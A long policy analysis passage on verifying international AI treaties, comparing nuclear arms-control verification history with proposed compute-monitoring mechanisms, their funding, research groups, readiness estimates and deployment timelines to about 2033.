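A treaty limiting warheads might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead. In July 1989, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences tested a way to do this on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. American physicists placed a gamma-ray detector on the launch tube of a cruise missile and, within minutes, identified uranium and plutonium in the missile's warhead.

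Detailed gamma-ray measurements worried weapons designers because they can also reveal how a warhead is built. Engineers responded with the information barrier, a sealed box containing a detector and a small computer. The computer checks the measurement against agreed criteria, such as whether the object contains weapons-grade plutonium, and shows a green or red light, while the measurement stays inside the box.

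The warhead's owner worries that the box might leak the measurement, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged the green light. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the owner will not let the inspector take the box away to examine it. The two sides can build several identical boxes and choose at random which to use and which to take apart but, as with sampling accelerators, the inspector may not recognise an altered box.

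The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to let the IAEA monitor material from dismantled weapons without learning weapons secrets. Mikhailov, by then Russia's atomic energy minister, was one of its founders. American engineers demonstrated an information barrier to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. The initiative ended in 2002 without an agreement in force. Russian engineers demonstrated their own device in 2009.

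Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007 to find out how a state without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector, with a cobalt source standing in for the plutonium. Their engineers built a barrier together and kept improving it, but the two countries had no warhead treaty to use it in.

In 2014, physicists at Princeton proposed a way to avoid the electronics, using a physical version of the zero-knowledge proofs in Cankaya's backup plan. Neutrons pass through the object into detectors filled with tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. If a genuine warhead would add 600 bubbles to one detector, the owner secretly preloads it with 400, for a total of 1,000. The owner prepares every detector to reach the same total, so for a genuine warhead the inspector sees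 1,000 bubbles in each, apart from random variation. A fake would produce different totals. To stop the owner from preparing detectors to suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which ones to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead already accepted as genuine. The team tested the principle on metal cubes in 2016.

No treaty has put an information barrier into routine use. Inspectors under American and Russian missile treaties have instead used neutron detectors, which reveal much less about a warhead's design.

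### IAEA seals and cameras

The IAEA has been more successful at bringing new devices into service. Its basic metal seal dates from the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire through the lid of a container and closes the ends inside a small metal cap. The agency has photographed scratches on the inside of the cap, so its staff can later check that nobody has replaced the cap. Newer electronic seals send light through a fibre loop and record each time someone opens the loop. Surveillance cameras sign their pictures digitally and sit in tamper-evident housings.

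A new device usually goes through these stages:

1. The agency sets out what inspectors need, and a member state often pays a laboratory or company to develop it.
2. The developer builds a prototype and tests it against heat, radiation and power failures.
3. A separate laboratory tries to defeat it, and the developer fixes the weaknesses.
4. Inspectors try it in working nuclear facilities.
5. The agency authorises it for inspections, then buys stock, trains staff and phases out the old model.

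The current generation of cameras was developed in the mid-2000s and first used around 2011, roughly five or six years later. Replacing the previous generation, which dated from the 1990s, took several more years.

The agency had advantages that warhead engineers lacked. It already had treaties, access to sites and a permanent staff of inspectors who needed the equipment. A seal also protects a container without measuring anything secret. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the agency does not depend on any one device, since it compares its inspection data with states' declarations and other information.

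### The stages compared

In the table, a joint trial means one in which the future parties took part together. The IAEA dates are approximate.

| Technology | Funding to prototype | Prototype to joint trial | Trial to routine use | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vela satellites | 1–2 years (1960–62) | No joint trial needed | 1–2 years from prototype to launch (1963) | None serious |
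| CORRTEX | Prototype working by 1986 | About 2 years (1986–88) | 2 years to ratification (1990) | Political |
| Test-ban network | 8 years from expert group to first joint trial (1976–84) | Included in the 8 years | 16 years to provisional service (2000); treaty still not in force | Both, now mainly political |
| Trilateral Initiative | 4 years (1996–2000) | Shown to Russian experts the same year | Never | Both |
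| UK–Norway barrier | About 2 years (2007–09) | Same year | Never | Both |
| Zero-knowledge test | 2 years from proposal to experiment (2014–16) | None yet | None yet | Both |
| IAEA cameras | 5–6 years, including field trials | Included in the 5–6 years | Several years to replace old cameras | Technical and administrative |

Prototypes came fairly quickly in most of these cases. The longest delays came afterwards, when using an instrument required either a treaty or an opponent's trust.

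Those two causes are hard to separate. Politicians used real technical uncertainty to delay the threshold treaty, and the delay then kept scientists from collecting data that would have reduced the uncertainty. Warhead engineers faced a difficult problem, but they also worked for years with no treaty in prospect. With one, and a larger budget, they might have found an acceptable barrier, so their record is weak evidence that the problem takes decades to solve.

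The nine months between the 1987 summit and the second joint test are also a poor guide to how fast a new field can move, because the scientists already had working instruments and almost 30 years of research to draw on.

### Where AI verification could move faster

AI accelerators are commercial products, and their makers release a new generation about every two years. A government that wanted a new security feature could add it to a design cycle that customers already pay for, whereas nobody would build a global seismic network for commercial reasons.

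Trials should also be much cheaper. The 1988 experiment produced data from two explosions. The AI pilots now being built could run thousands of permitted and forbidden jobs on the same rack, and researchers could publish the results because they can use open models. Warhead engineers, by contrast, had to practise on substitutes or get permission to measure secret objects.

Harack identifies another advantage: both governments can examine a verification program byte by byte and confirm that it reports only what they have agreed to, whereas a human inspector remembers whatever they see. Examining the program doesn't show whether the hardware runs it faithfully, which was also the hard question for information barriers.

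### Where the warhead record is a warning

Engineers working on warhead inspections struggled to trust even very simple computers. One group built an information barrier using the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors, partly because nobody making chips then would have thought to sabotage a future warhead inspection. An H100 AI chip has more than 20 million times as many transistors.

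The comparison matters most for devices that must process secrets and give an answer both sides trust, such as the guarantee processor in flexHEG or the auditing computers in a recomputation scheme. Current clamps and passive splitters are more like seismometers, because they measure a physical signal and the verifier can supply and inspect them. The test-ban network already combines such sensors with digital signatures and tamper detectors on equipment enclosures (CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*), although local institutions in the host countries operate the stations. AI verification could therefore have useful sensors well before it has a trusted computer. Harack expects a more complete system to take "a few years" of research, engineering and policymaking. That is plausible for prototypes, but no information barrier has yet gone from prototype to routine use.

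Frequent chip replacement also creates work for the verifier. In 2025, the CTBTO certified one new station but had to revalidate ten existing ones after changes such as new equipment. An AI verification device tailored to one accelerator would be about three generations out of date on arrival if it took five or six years to develop and test, as the IAEA's cameras did. Designers could reduce this problem by attaching devices to parts of a data center that change more slowly, such as its power supply and outside network links, and by testing new chips before they go on sale.

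Finally, a nuclear explosion produces signals that cross borders, so a country can detect many tests without its rival's help. A training run produces no comparable signal, and most of the proposed AI checks need equipment inside the other side's data centers, which makes a joint trial much harder to skip.

Unrelated rules can block a trial that both sides want. In 1979, the United States proposed a seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted within months. By then, the United States had tightened controls on technology exports after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment. A joint AI trial could face the same obstacle, because recomputation needs fast accelerators and US law restricts their export to China.

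## Who is building and paying

AI verification depends mostly on a small number of startups, nonprofits, university researchers and private donors, whereas Project Vela was a Pentagon programme from the beginning. The think tank IFP wrote in 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification.

### What each group produces

| Main output | Groups | Examples |
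|---|---|---|
| Working equipment | Amodo, Lucid Computing | Recomputation pilot on a rack of H200s; testbed with 16 H100s |
| Architectures and research plans | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, MIRI, RAND | Designs for network taps and auditing clusters; lists of unsolved problems |
| Chip policy and cost estimates | IAPS, CNAS, CSET | Price of a ping network; forecasts of development time |
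| Attacks, proofs and sensors | University laboratories | Forged attestations; zero-knowledge proofs; tamper detection |
| Company prototypes | Anthropic | Outputs tied to a specific set of model weights |
| Public research and testing | ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The flexHEG report; trials of confidential auditing |

Of the two companies in the first row, Amodo builds components and combines them into a pilot, while Lucid is setting up a place to test such systems by attacking them. Lucid also plans to publish a standard format for declaring jobs, its red team's methods and an open-source reference architecture. Other teams could reuse all three even if Lucid's own system fails.

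Policy researchers are more numerous and more widely spread. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led from Oxford, lists more than 20 affiliations, including Harvard's Belfer Center and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In a RAND-led study, Baker and colleagues turned this kind of research into a list of 14 selected challenges for engineers and funders, ranging from tamper-proof server enclosures to persuading chipmakers to adopt new designs. Three of the 14 are funding, pilot programmes and red teaming.

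University researchers presented much of their verification work in May 2026 at a workshop that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside a major computer-security conference. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a group at the University of Illinois is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs of inference. The University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab hope to extend such proofs to the amount of computation used in training, which a treaty could limit. A Harvard researcher presented a recomputation prototype, and one from Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering.

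More than 100 people attended the workshop, twice IFP's count for the whole field. The numbers probably differ because the workshop also covered commercial auditing and confidential computing, and many attendees would not describe their work as treaty verification.

There are also fewer independent teams than organisations. Gabriel Kulp, for example, co-wrote the RAND-led study and took power measurements through MATS on a GPU hosted by Amodo. Cankaya wrote MIRI's reference architecture and led the Oxford-affiliated paper on the Secure Gateway Device. This overlap helps a small field move quickly, but it means agreement between two reports may come from the same few people.

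### Work outside the United States and Britain

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, brought about 40 people to Berkeley for two days to plan verification for future treaties. The attendees mostly agreed to start with add-on devices and a small auditing cluster, as in Cankaya's reference architecture. They also discussed when to involve Chinese researchers. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that they concluded China has an emerging AI safety community but that its treaty verification community is "essentially nonexistent".

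Little Chinese work aimed at treaties is visible, though people meeting in California might not know about classified projects or work published only in Chinese. The nearest equivalent is Kimi's Vendor Verifier, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI made for a commercial purpose, to help check whether other companies are serving its models faithfully. Cankaya points out that it works only for models with public weights, because the checker needs a local copy to compare against. A treaty would mostly concern models whose weights are secret.

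The affiliations in the Oxford-led report include the Technion in Israel and the Spanish-language Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, but it is a policy report and doesn't show that either is building hardware.

The gap in China matters most. Soviet scientists came to the 1988 nuclear experiments with decades of practice. If China agreed to a joint AI trial next year, it would have plenty of capable chip and security engineers, but perhaps none who had tried to break a network tap or a recomputation scheme. Those engineers would have to learn the designs before they could trust them.

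### Private grants and two much larger budgets

The largest early grants came from philanthropy. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $4.1 million for flexHEG research. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy announced that it expected to give $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which would bring the total from the two funders to between $6.1 million and $14.1 million.

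ARIA commissioned the flexHEG report and funds the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which davidad set up. That programme is mainly about mathematical guarantees for AI systems, so counting its whole budget would greatly exaggerate public spending on treaty hardware.

The opportunities advertised in 2026 were mostly meant to bring in new people. The organisers of the FAR.AI workshop offered quick research grants, with applications due in early June. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field. IFP offered $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding money and a team to carry it out. The total above excludes these awards and whatever companies and think tanks spend from their own budgets.

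Those budgets must be significant. If 50 people each cost $400,000 a year, the figure assumed earlier for flexHEG engineers, the field would spend $20 million a year on labour alone. Many of them probably cost less, but two grant programmes spread over several years could not pay for them all.

| Budget | Amount | Compared with $14.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| The two grant programmes, 2024–25 | $6.1–14.1 million | – |
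| Vela Uniform, yearly rate in the early 1960s | $66 million, or roughly $700 million today | About 50 times as much, every year |
| Nvidia's development of Blackwell | About $10 billion | About 700 times as much |

The Blackwell figure is an estimate that Jensen Huang gave CNBC in March 2024. Neither comparison is quite fair, because Vela Uniform paid for explosions and seismic stations, and tapping an accelerator's cables doesn't require designing a new accelerator. The grants look more adequate beside the $670,000 estimated earlier for a demonstration Secure Gateway Device, since even the smaller total would pay for nine of them.

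Funding falls short once the work moves to realistic hardware. IFP says one rack-scale system costs more than $3 million, so buying one would have used up most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $4.1 million. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

### The July statement and what followed

Employees of the leading AI laboratories published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for pacing that work. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they do not mention chips, name a sum or say which agency should act. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the statement in full.

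A copy of the signature list saved on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later, and IFP's report gives more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

However, support varied between companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn workforce figures, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. SpaceX's AI division was missing. A treaty would need the cooperation of every large developer, including those whose staff did not sign.

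There is little sign that public money for verification followed. Axios reported within days that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with the White House about building the tools. In September, the state lawmakers behind three frontier AI safety laws called for coordinated pacing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But they addressed the letter to the laboratories and urged them to set up a framework among themselves.

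In December, six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors and publish plans for technical safety controls by December 31, and have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They might still help indirectly, because auditors could create demand for proof of which model is running, something Anthropic has promised to prototype.

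The closest federal research programme is *AI Forge*, which the Pentagon's research agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed with CAISI. DARPA's page for the programme lists three areas: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and resistance to deliberate attacks. All three concern how models behave, so they would do little to help a verifier find out whether a cluster was training a model.

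A government-funded institute in Europe hosts Lucid's testbed. At this stage, a working cluster and a red team may help the field more than a modest grant would.

### IFP's proposed consortium

IFP's report responds to the July statement with 23 recommendations, six of them on verification. The main one is to create an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. The consortium would decide what the technology needs to prove and by when, give grants to technical teams, and arrange for companies to lend or donate hardware. IFP also wants the consortium to coordinate a pilot data center that combines all the parts, and DARPA and the NSF to start their own verification programs.

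AIVEC would offer two kinds of prize. The simpler kind would pay anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as recognising a workload from its power use or speeding up cryptographic proofs. Entrants would not receive hardware, though those working on power monitoring could use the published H200 recordings.

The second kind is a contest in which the teams try to cheat one another:

1. AI companies and governments suggest agreements they might one day want to verify.
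2. Teams propose verification systems, and judges look for weaknesses on paper before choosing the best.
3. Each finalist gets a research budget and full access to a small cluster of less than 1 megawatt. At about 10 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server, that is at most 800 H100s.
4. The teams run real AI work under a series of mock agreements, and may install verification equipment on each other's clusters if both sides agree.
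5. Prizes go to teams that break an agreement without getting caught, or that prove another team has broken one.

This contest is a better test than most of the field has had so far because it pays people to cheat successfully. Designers who attack their own systems tend to try tricks they have already thought of. The results would still depend on who entered. Teams drawn from the same 50 people would lack the skills of an intelligence agency, so IFP wants professional attackers from intelligence agencies to test the pilot data center.

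An agency that found a way to defeat the equipment might keep it secret, in case it ever wanted to cheat or to catch someone else using the same method. A rival government such as China would have to assume this could happen, and would probably want to run its own attacks on a design from an American consortium before relying on it.

IFP considers a version funded by philanthropy, with no government role. It argues that US government involvement is probably crucial, because the government can bring competing laboratories together and knows which claims an agreement would need. It also expects official participation to build confidence in the technology. That seems right for American companies and officials, but US participation could reduce confidence in Beijing. IFP also recommends preparing verification measures through the existing US-China dialogue on AI, which would partly solve this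 problem, especially if Chinese teams could enter the contest.

### What the groups say they lack

The shortage of engineers is the easiest to document. Amodo, Lucid and RAND were all hiring in May 2026. Cankaya's list of people the field needs includes specialists in data-center networks, optical chips, analog circuits and high-frequency trading hardware, most of whom could earn more elsewhere. More than 1,300 AI lab employees have asked for pacing tools, but IFP counts only about 50 people building them. Even a few dozen temporary transfers from the labs would substantially enlarge that workforce.

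Companies could also ease the hardware shortage at little cost. The equipment that Amodo and Lucid share with outside researchers is too small to reproduce the traffic of a large training run. A developer that lent 256 accelerators for a month would give up about 187,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly $560,000 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. In return, it would learn whether the verification equipment slowed its software, before any government required that equipment.

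Finding red teams will take longer. A good attacker needs to understand AI workloads, firmware and physical tampering, and must have no stake in the design. Lucid's testbed has only one independent red team, attacking only 16 GPUs.

Money would help with all of these shortages, but it would help less with the fourth, a lack of agreement about what to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* asks companies and governments to say which claims matter most, because some tools can help verify only one claim. Lucid asks for the same thing. Without an answer, a team could spend two years perfecting a test for training, only for the eventual treaty to cover something else.

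The July statement, which is about automated AI research, makes this a real possibility. IFP, which calls the term "pacing" vague, suggests moving computing power from the riskiest research of that kind to customers and safety work. An AI agent that designs experiments and writes code is running inference, just as a chatbot is, so a cluster of such agents could pass an inference-only check while doing the work that the signatories want to be able to slow. To detect this, a verifier would need to know which model was running and what its answers were for. Amodo's list of example claims includes a check that the model used for internal research has passed agreed tests, but it doesn't cover what the model's answers are for.

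## Readiness estimates compared, and the milestones for each kind of treaty term

The choice of what to verify depends partly on timing, since negotiators will hesitate to agree to a term that nobody can check for a decade. Five teams have published assessments of the options since late 2024, and their estimates of when the same mechanisms will be ready appear to differ by years.

Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers: currently deployable (readiness levels 7–9), near-term (4–6), requires R&D (2–3) and speculative (1). The ratings are one author's reading of the literature, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

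Scher and Thiergart rate each mechanism's feasibility as high, medium or low and estimate how long it would take to design and implement. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. At the upper limit of 200 person-years, one such mechanism would occupy all 50 people IFP counted for four years. The estimated periods have not begun, because they assume a level of political will that does not yet exist, like that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. MIRI's March 2026 summary of their work gives no new estimates.

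| Mechanism | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart | *Verification for International AI Governance* | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable | High, under 1 year | – | Ready once a treaty grants access |
| Ping-based location | Near-term | High, 2–4 years | – | Shown on an H100; untested against a state |
| Confidential computing | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–3 years for secure signing on the chip | Could roll out rapidly | Covers a 72-GPU rack, but researchers have forged CPU attestations |
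| Power monitoring | Deployable for coarse detection, near-term for recognising AI | High, under 2 years | – | Works on single GPUs in the laboratory |
| Network taps | – | – | Perhaps several months | First pilot under construction |
| Re-running declared work | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–5 years | – | Exact for some inference; unsolved for large training runs |
| Limits on links between chips | Speculative on the chip, near-term outside it | High, under 1 year | – | Easy to fit, but less useful than in 2024 |
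| Inference-only chips | – | Medium, 1–4 years | – | No product designed to prevent training |
| On-chip meters and licences | Requires R&D | Multiple years | Several years | No known prototype |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Medium, 2–5 years | – | Separate parts only |
| Rules on data-center computing as a whole | – | – | Unverifiable today, verifiable after five years of serious effort | No complete system |

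(A dash means that there is no directly comparable rating.)

The other two assessments give no years. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think that a state could probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress, and that the last three need little preparation. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a violation can become before each approach stops working.

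### Why the ratings differ

Much of the disagreement about pings comes from different assumptions about the opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume one of the most capable states, which has the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on cheating. They want verification to make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They doubt that the keys in current chips would withstand attack by such a state, and expect better-protected chips to take at least two years. Ansari rates software on existing chips as near-term, but rates a version with strong tamper resistance as "requires R&D", so the two assessments nearly agree when the opponent is the same.

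The estimates in the table differ most on limits on links between chips, mostly because they assume different hardware. Ansari calls these limits speculative if the chip itself must enforce them. Scher and Thiergart would use specialised networking equipment outside the chips, monitored by cameras and inspectors, and think this could be ready in under a year. Ansari's rating for external limits is much closer to theirs, at near-term.

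The assessments also differ on what counts as ready. Ansari's "deployable" tier includes mechanisms with only a functional prototype. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months, but allows five years for verifying rules on data-center computing as a whole. The shorter figure is plausible for a first device, but it leaves little time to test the device against attacks or for two governments to agree that it works.

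The sharpest contradiction between the readiness estimates comes from different assumptions about inspectors' access. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today. These estimates could both be right. The draft treaty would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips and would have hardware switched off where verification failed. The other report deliberately assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will run secret work on the same kinds of chips, and looks for verification methods they could accept.

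### Ratings that 2026 has overtaken

Ansari's April 2026 review put confidential computing in the R&D tier largely because it could protect only one GPU at a time, but that limit no longer applied when the review appeared. The low rating is still right for a treaty between rival states, because an attacker can forge the attestations with cheap devices attached to a server's memory. "Near-term" would be a fairer rating for checking a company whose servers are in a guarded building.

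Experiments on single GPUs since Ansari's review have slightly raised the readiness of power monitoring. They support a readiness level of about 4, the bottom of the near-term tier.

In 2026, Cankaya demonstrated exact reproduction of a GPU's answers, which brings re-running inference closer to the one-year end of Scher and Thiergart's range. There has been no similar advance for large training runs.

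Limits on links between chips have become less useful. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that better distributed training might defeat them, and developers have since trained larger models over slow connections. The equipment is as easy to install as before, but it would now have to impose much tighter limits.

Inference-only chips can also look more ready than they are. MIRI notes a growing market for specialised inference chips from firms such as Groq. These would probably be inefficient for the main stage of training, if they worked at all, but a determined state might use them anyway. A treaty would need chips deliberately designed to be bad at training.

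### Are the mechanisms a treaty needs the least mature?

Ansari's main conclusion is that the mechanisms most needed for treaty verification are also the least mature. Four of the six entries on Ansari's core list for a multilateral treaty are in the R&D tier: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, flexHEG and hardware off-switches. The other two are physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain.

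The other two weaken the claim, because Ansari rates inspection as deployable today and supply-chain controls as near-term or better. Off-switches enforce an agreement, so a treaty that only verified compliance would not need them. The list of 20 also does not list network taps separately, although they are central to most designs that avoid new chips.

How well the conclusion holds up depends on the claim:

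- **Location.** Pings and inspections work with chips already in service. The weak point is the security of the keys, and inspectors can partly make up for that by opening racks.
- **Inference only.** Taps, re-running and current clamps could together do much of a meter's job. On NASA's scale, re-running inference and clamping a single GPU would probably score about 4. The Secure Gateway Device, which exists only as a software simulation, would score about 3. On-chip metering scores 2 or 3.
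- **Training under agreed rules.** A verifier would need taps between accelerators, including on copper cables, for which nobody has built a suitable tap. It would also need a way to re-run parts of a training job reliably. Ansari's conclusion holds here, with or without new chips.

For an inference-only agreement, the retrofits are only slightly more mature than the on-chip designs. Their main advantage is that they can be deployed before a new generation of chips replaces the old one.

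According to Baker and colleagues, this speed comes with larger margins of error, because devices outside the chip have to infer what the chip is doing. They also think precise results might require a sensor or tap for nearly every accelerator, which would mean millions of devices. Monitoring pods of 256 accelerators instead would take about 79,000 boundaries for the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts. The equipment for this would be much easier to manufacture, but the approach works only where the permitted work fits inside a pod.

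### What each milestone should require

A demonstrator should detect undeclared work on at least one rack without exposing the prover's secrets. A red-team result should come from people who did not design the system and should include the attacks that succeeded. A cluster-scale test should run for weeks on thousands of accelerators, during ordinary repairs and software updates. In a joint trial, each government should be allowed to cheat on its own machines while the other tries to detect it.

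Installation is complete when the accounting test, C − V < L, can be passed. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 100,000 accelerators perform about 10^26 operations in a month. If the smallest forbidden run is 10^24 operations, the verifier has to confirm 99% of that work as permitted, or about 99.9% if the prover could spread a hidden run over a year. If the smallest forbidden run is 10^25 operations, the verifier has to confirm 90% for a month or about 99% for a year.

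| Milestone | Location | Inference only | Training under agreed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working demonstrator | Met: timed pings on an H100 | Partly met: re-running and power monitoring work separately, and a combined pilot is under construction | Not met: the nearest result is training on eight GPUs in confidential mode |
| Published red-team result | Not met for pings | Partly met: researchers have tried to fool power monitors, but nobody has red-teamed recomputation | Not met for a complete system, though forged attestations already defeat one approach |
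| Test at cluster scale | Partly met: Nvidia's software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but its documentation describes no timed reply from the GPU | Not met | Not met |
| Joint trial by rival states | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Manufacture and installation | Partly met: many Nvidia chips can sign replies, but nobody has built a treaty network of landmarks | Not met | Not met |

Location verification is well ahead, mainly because export controls gave companies and governments a reason to work on it. The missing red-team result should be the cheapest gap to close. A team with a few H100s could try to extract the chips' keys, or answer location pings from somewhere other than the declared site, without needing a treaty or a cluster.

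The inference-only column could change soon. If Amodo's pilot works and an independent team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, an inference-only agreement would have met its first two milestones. The training column will probably change more slowly, because several of its entries depend on unsolved research.

### How hidden sites change the target

A verifier could meet every milestone in that table and still miss an undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain manageable as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Finding hidden chips is most likely to fail first.

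Part of their evidence comes from a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. The table gives their description of each size of site and the time its chips would need to reach the training limits in four proposed treaties, at the rate assumed earlier for an H100. Scher and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 operations in their draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest 10^25, and the limit in the other two proposals is 10^27.

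| Hidden H100s | What an outsider might see | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

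Satellites would therefore be a useful safeguard for a treaty with a limit of 10^27, but a poor one at 10^24, because a site too small to stand out could exceed that limit in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be hard to hide. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

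A register of chips is much more important when the limit is low. Better algorithms will probably push limits down, so a verification system that is adequate when a treaty begins may need a more complete register a few years later.

### Pilots, attacks, then mass production

Baker and colleagues recommend that engineers first develop the devices and run pilots. World-class red teams, perhaps from intelligence agencies or an international competition, should then attack the devices, and manufacturing and adoption should come last. The organisations needed for the later steps have little time to spare, and this order keeps them from spending it on designs that an ordinary pilot would have ruled out.

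A mistake also gets more expensive at each step. Engineers can change a pilot in days, but Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside links of 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, which scales to about $90 million for all 20.2 million frontier chips. This is a minimum, because it covers only parts and assumes that every chip sits in a very large site. Even so, a government could afford to start making taps before the last test and throw them away if they failed, but it could not take that risk with accelerators.

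### Two routes from December 2026

The table adds up published durations for two routes, assuming that serious work starts in December 2026. The new-chip route uses the CNAS estimates of 18 months to four years for development and four years for deployment. The retrofit route is for an inference-only agreement and uses durations from similar projects.

| Step | New chips | Retrofitted taps |
|---|---|---|
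| Development and pilot | 1.5–4 years | 1–2 years |
| Red-teaming and repairs | In parallel with design, on prototypes and sample chips | Up to 18 months, partly in parallel with the pilot |
| Joint trial | In parallel with deployment | 9 months to 2 years |
| Manufacture and installation | 4 years | 1 year, possibly in parallel with the trial |
| Total | 5.5–8 years | 2.5–6.5 years |
| Finish | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 | Mid-2029 to mid-2033 |

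On the new-chip route, almost everything except design and deployment can happen in parallel. Red teams could attack a prototype on a reprogrammable chip while engineers were still designing the final one. If they didn't find a serious flaw until they tested sample chips, a re-spin would add three to six months. More money for treaty trials would do little to speed up this route, because it would still take time for customers to buy the new chips and for the old ones to become a small share of the total.

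The retrofit durations draw on Scher and Thiergart's estimate that a secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips would take one to two years to develop, then a year to mass-produce and fit. Taps are a different device, but the job is similar. The 18-month figure comes from the schedule for Lucid's testbed, although the testbed's first version does not copy traffic. The joint-trial figures come from the 1988 nuclear test experiments and are nine months if counted from the summit agreement, or about two years if counted from CORRTEX's working prototype.

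In the fast case, 18 months covers both the pilot and the attacks. The joint trial then takes place during the year of manufacturing, for a total of two and a half years. In the slow case nothing overlaps:

2 + 1.5 + 2 + 1 = 6.5 years.

The fast case is optimistic because it assumes that the first design needs no major changes, that rival governments agree to a trial by mid-2028 and that the field finds many more engineers. The middle of the range, around 2031, seems more believable. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a similar estimate of five years of serious effort.

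Registering chips, setting up landmarks for pings, training inspectors and building the auditing clusters could all happen alongside either route without delaying it. *Verification for International AI Governance* also calls for a neutral data center that the parties would build and guard together, where programs could check secret data without showing it to either side. Construction could begin before the taps were ready, but choosing a location both governments trusted might take longer than building the center.

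For limits on training, retrofits lose most of their advantage over new chips. Cankaya expects a tap for copper cables to need at least a year of work before manufacturing, and Scher and Thiergart allow up to five years for re-running declared work. If that took all five years and a two-year joint trial followed, the retrofit route would finish at the end of 2033, well within the range for new chips. A government seeking to limit training would therefore have good reason to fund both routes. They would also fail in different ways, since a backdoor in an accelerator would not affect a passive splitter.

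Governments can demand new features in chips while a few firms make nearly all of them. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, that leverage erodes by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036. Even the fastest version of the new-chip route would finish just as the leverage ran out in the pessimistic scenario. Retrofits are less exposed to this loss of leverage because the verifier can have its own devices made, but they also depend on knowing where the chips are, which will become harder if more countries can produce them.

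### Inspectors first, hardware later

A treaty could start before either route was complete. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes with a staged plan for reaching the full agreement, which itself phases in its verification methods. Governments would first locate existing chips through mandatory reports, supply-chain records, intelligence and inspections, and would move them into monitored facilities where inspectors would have continuous physical access. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant functions for the chips, which would allow more kinds of permitted work with fewer intrusive inspections.

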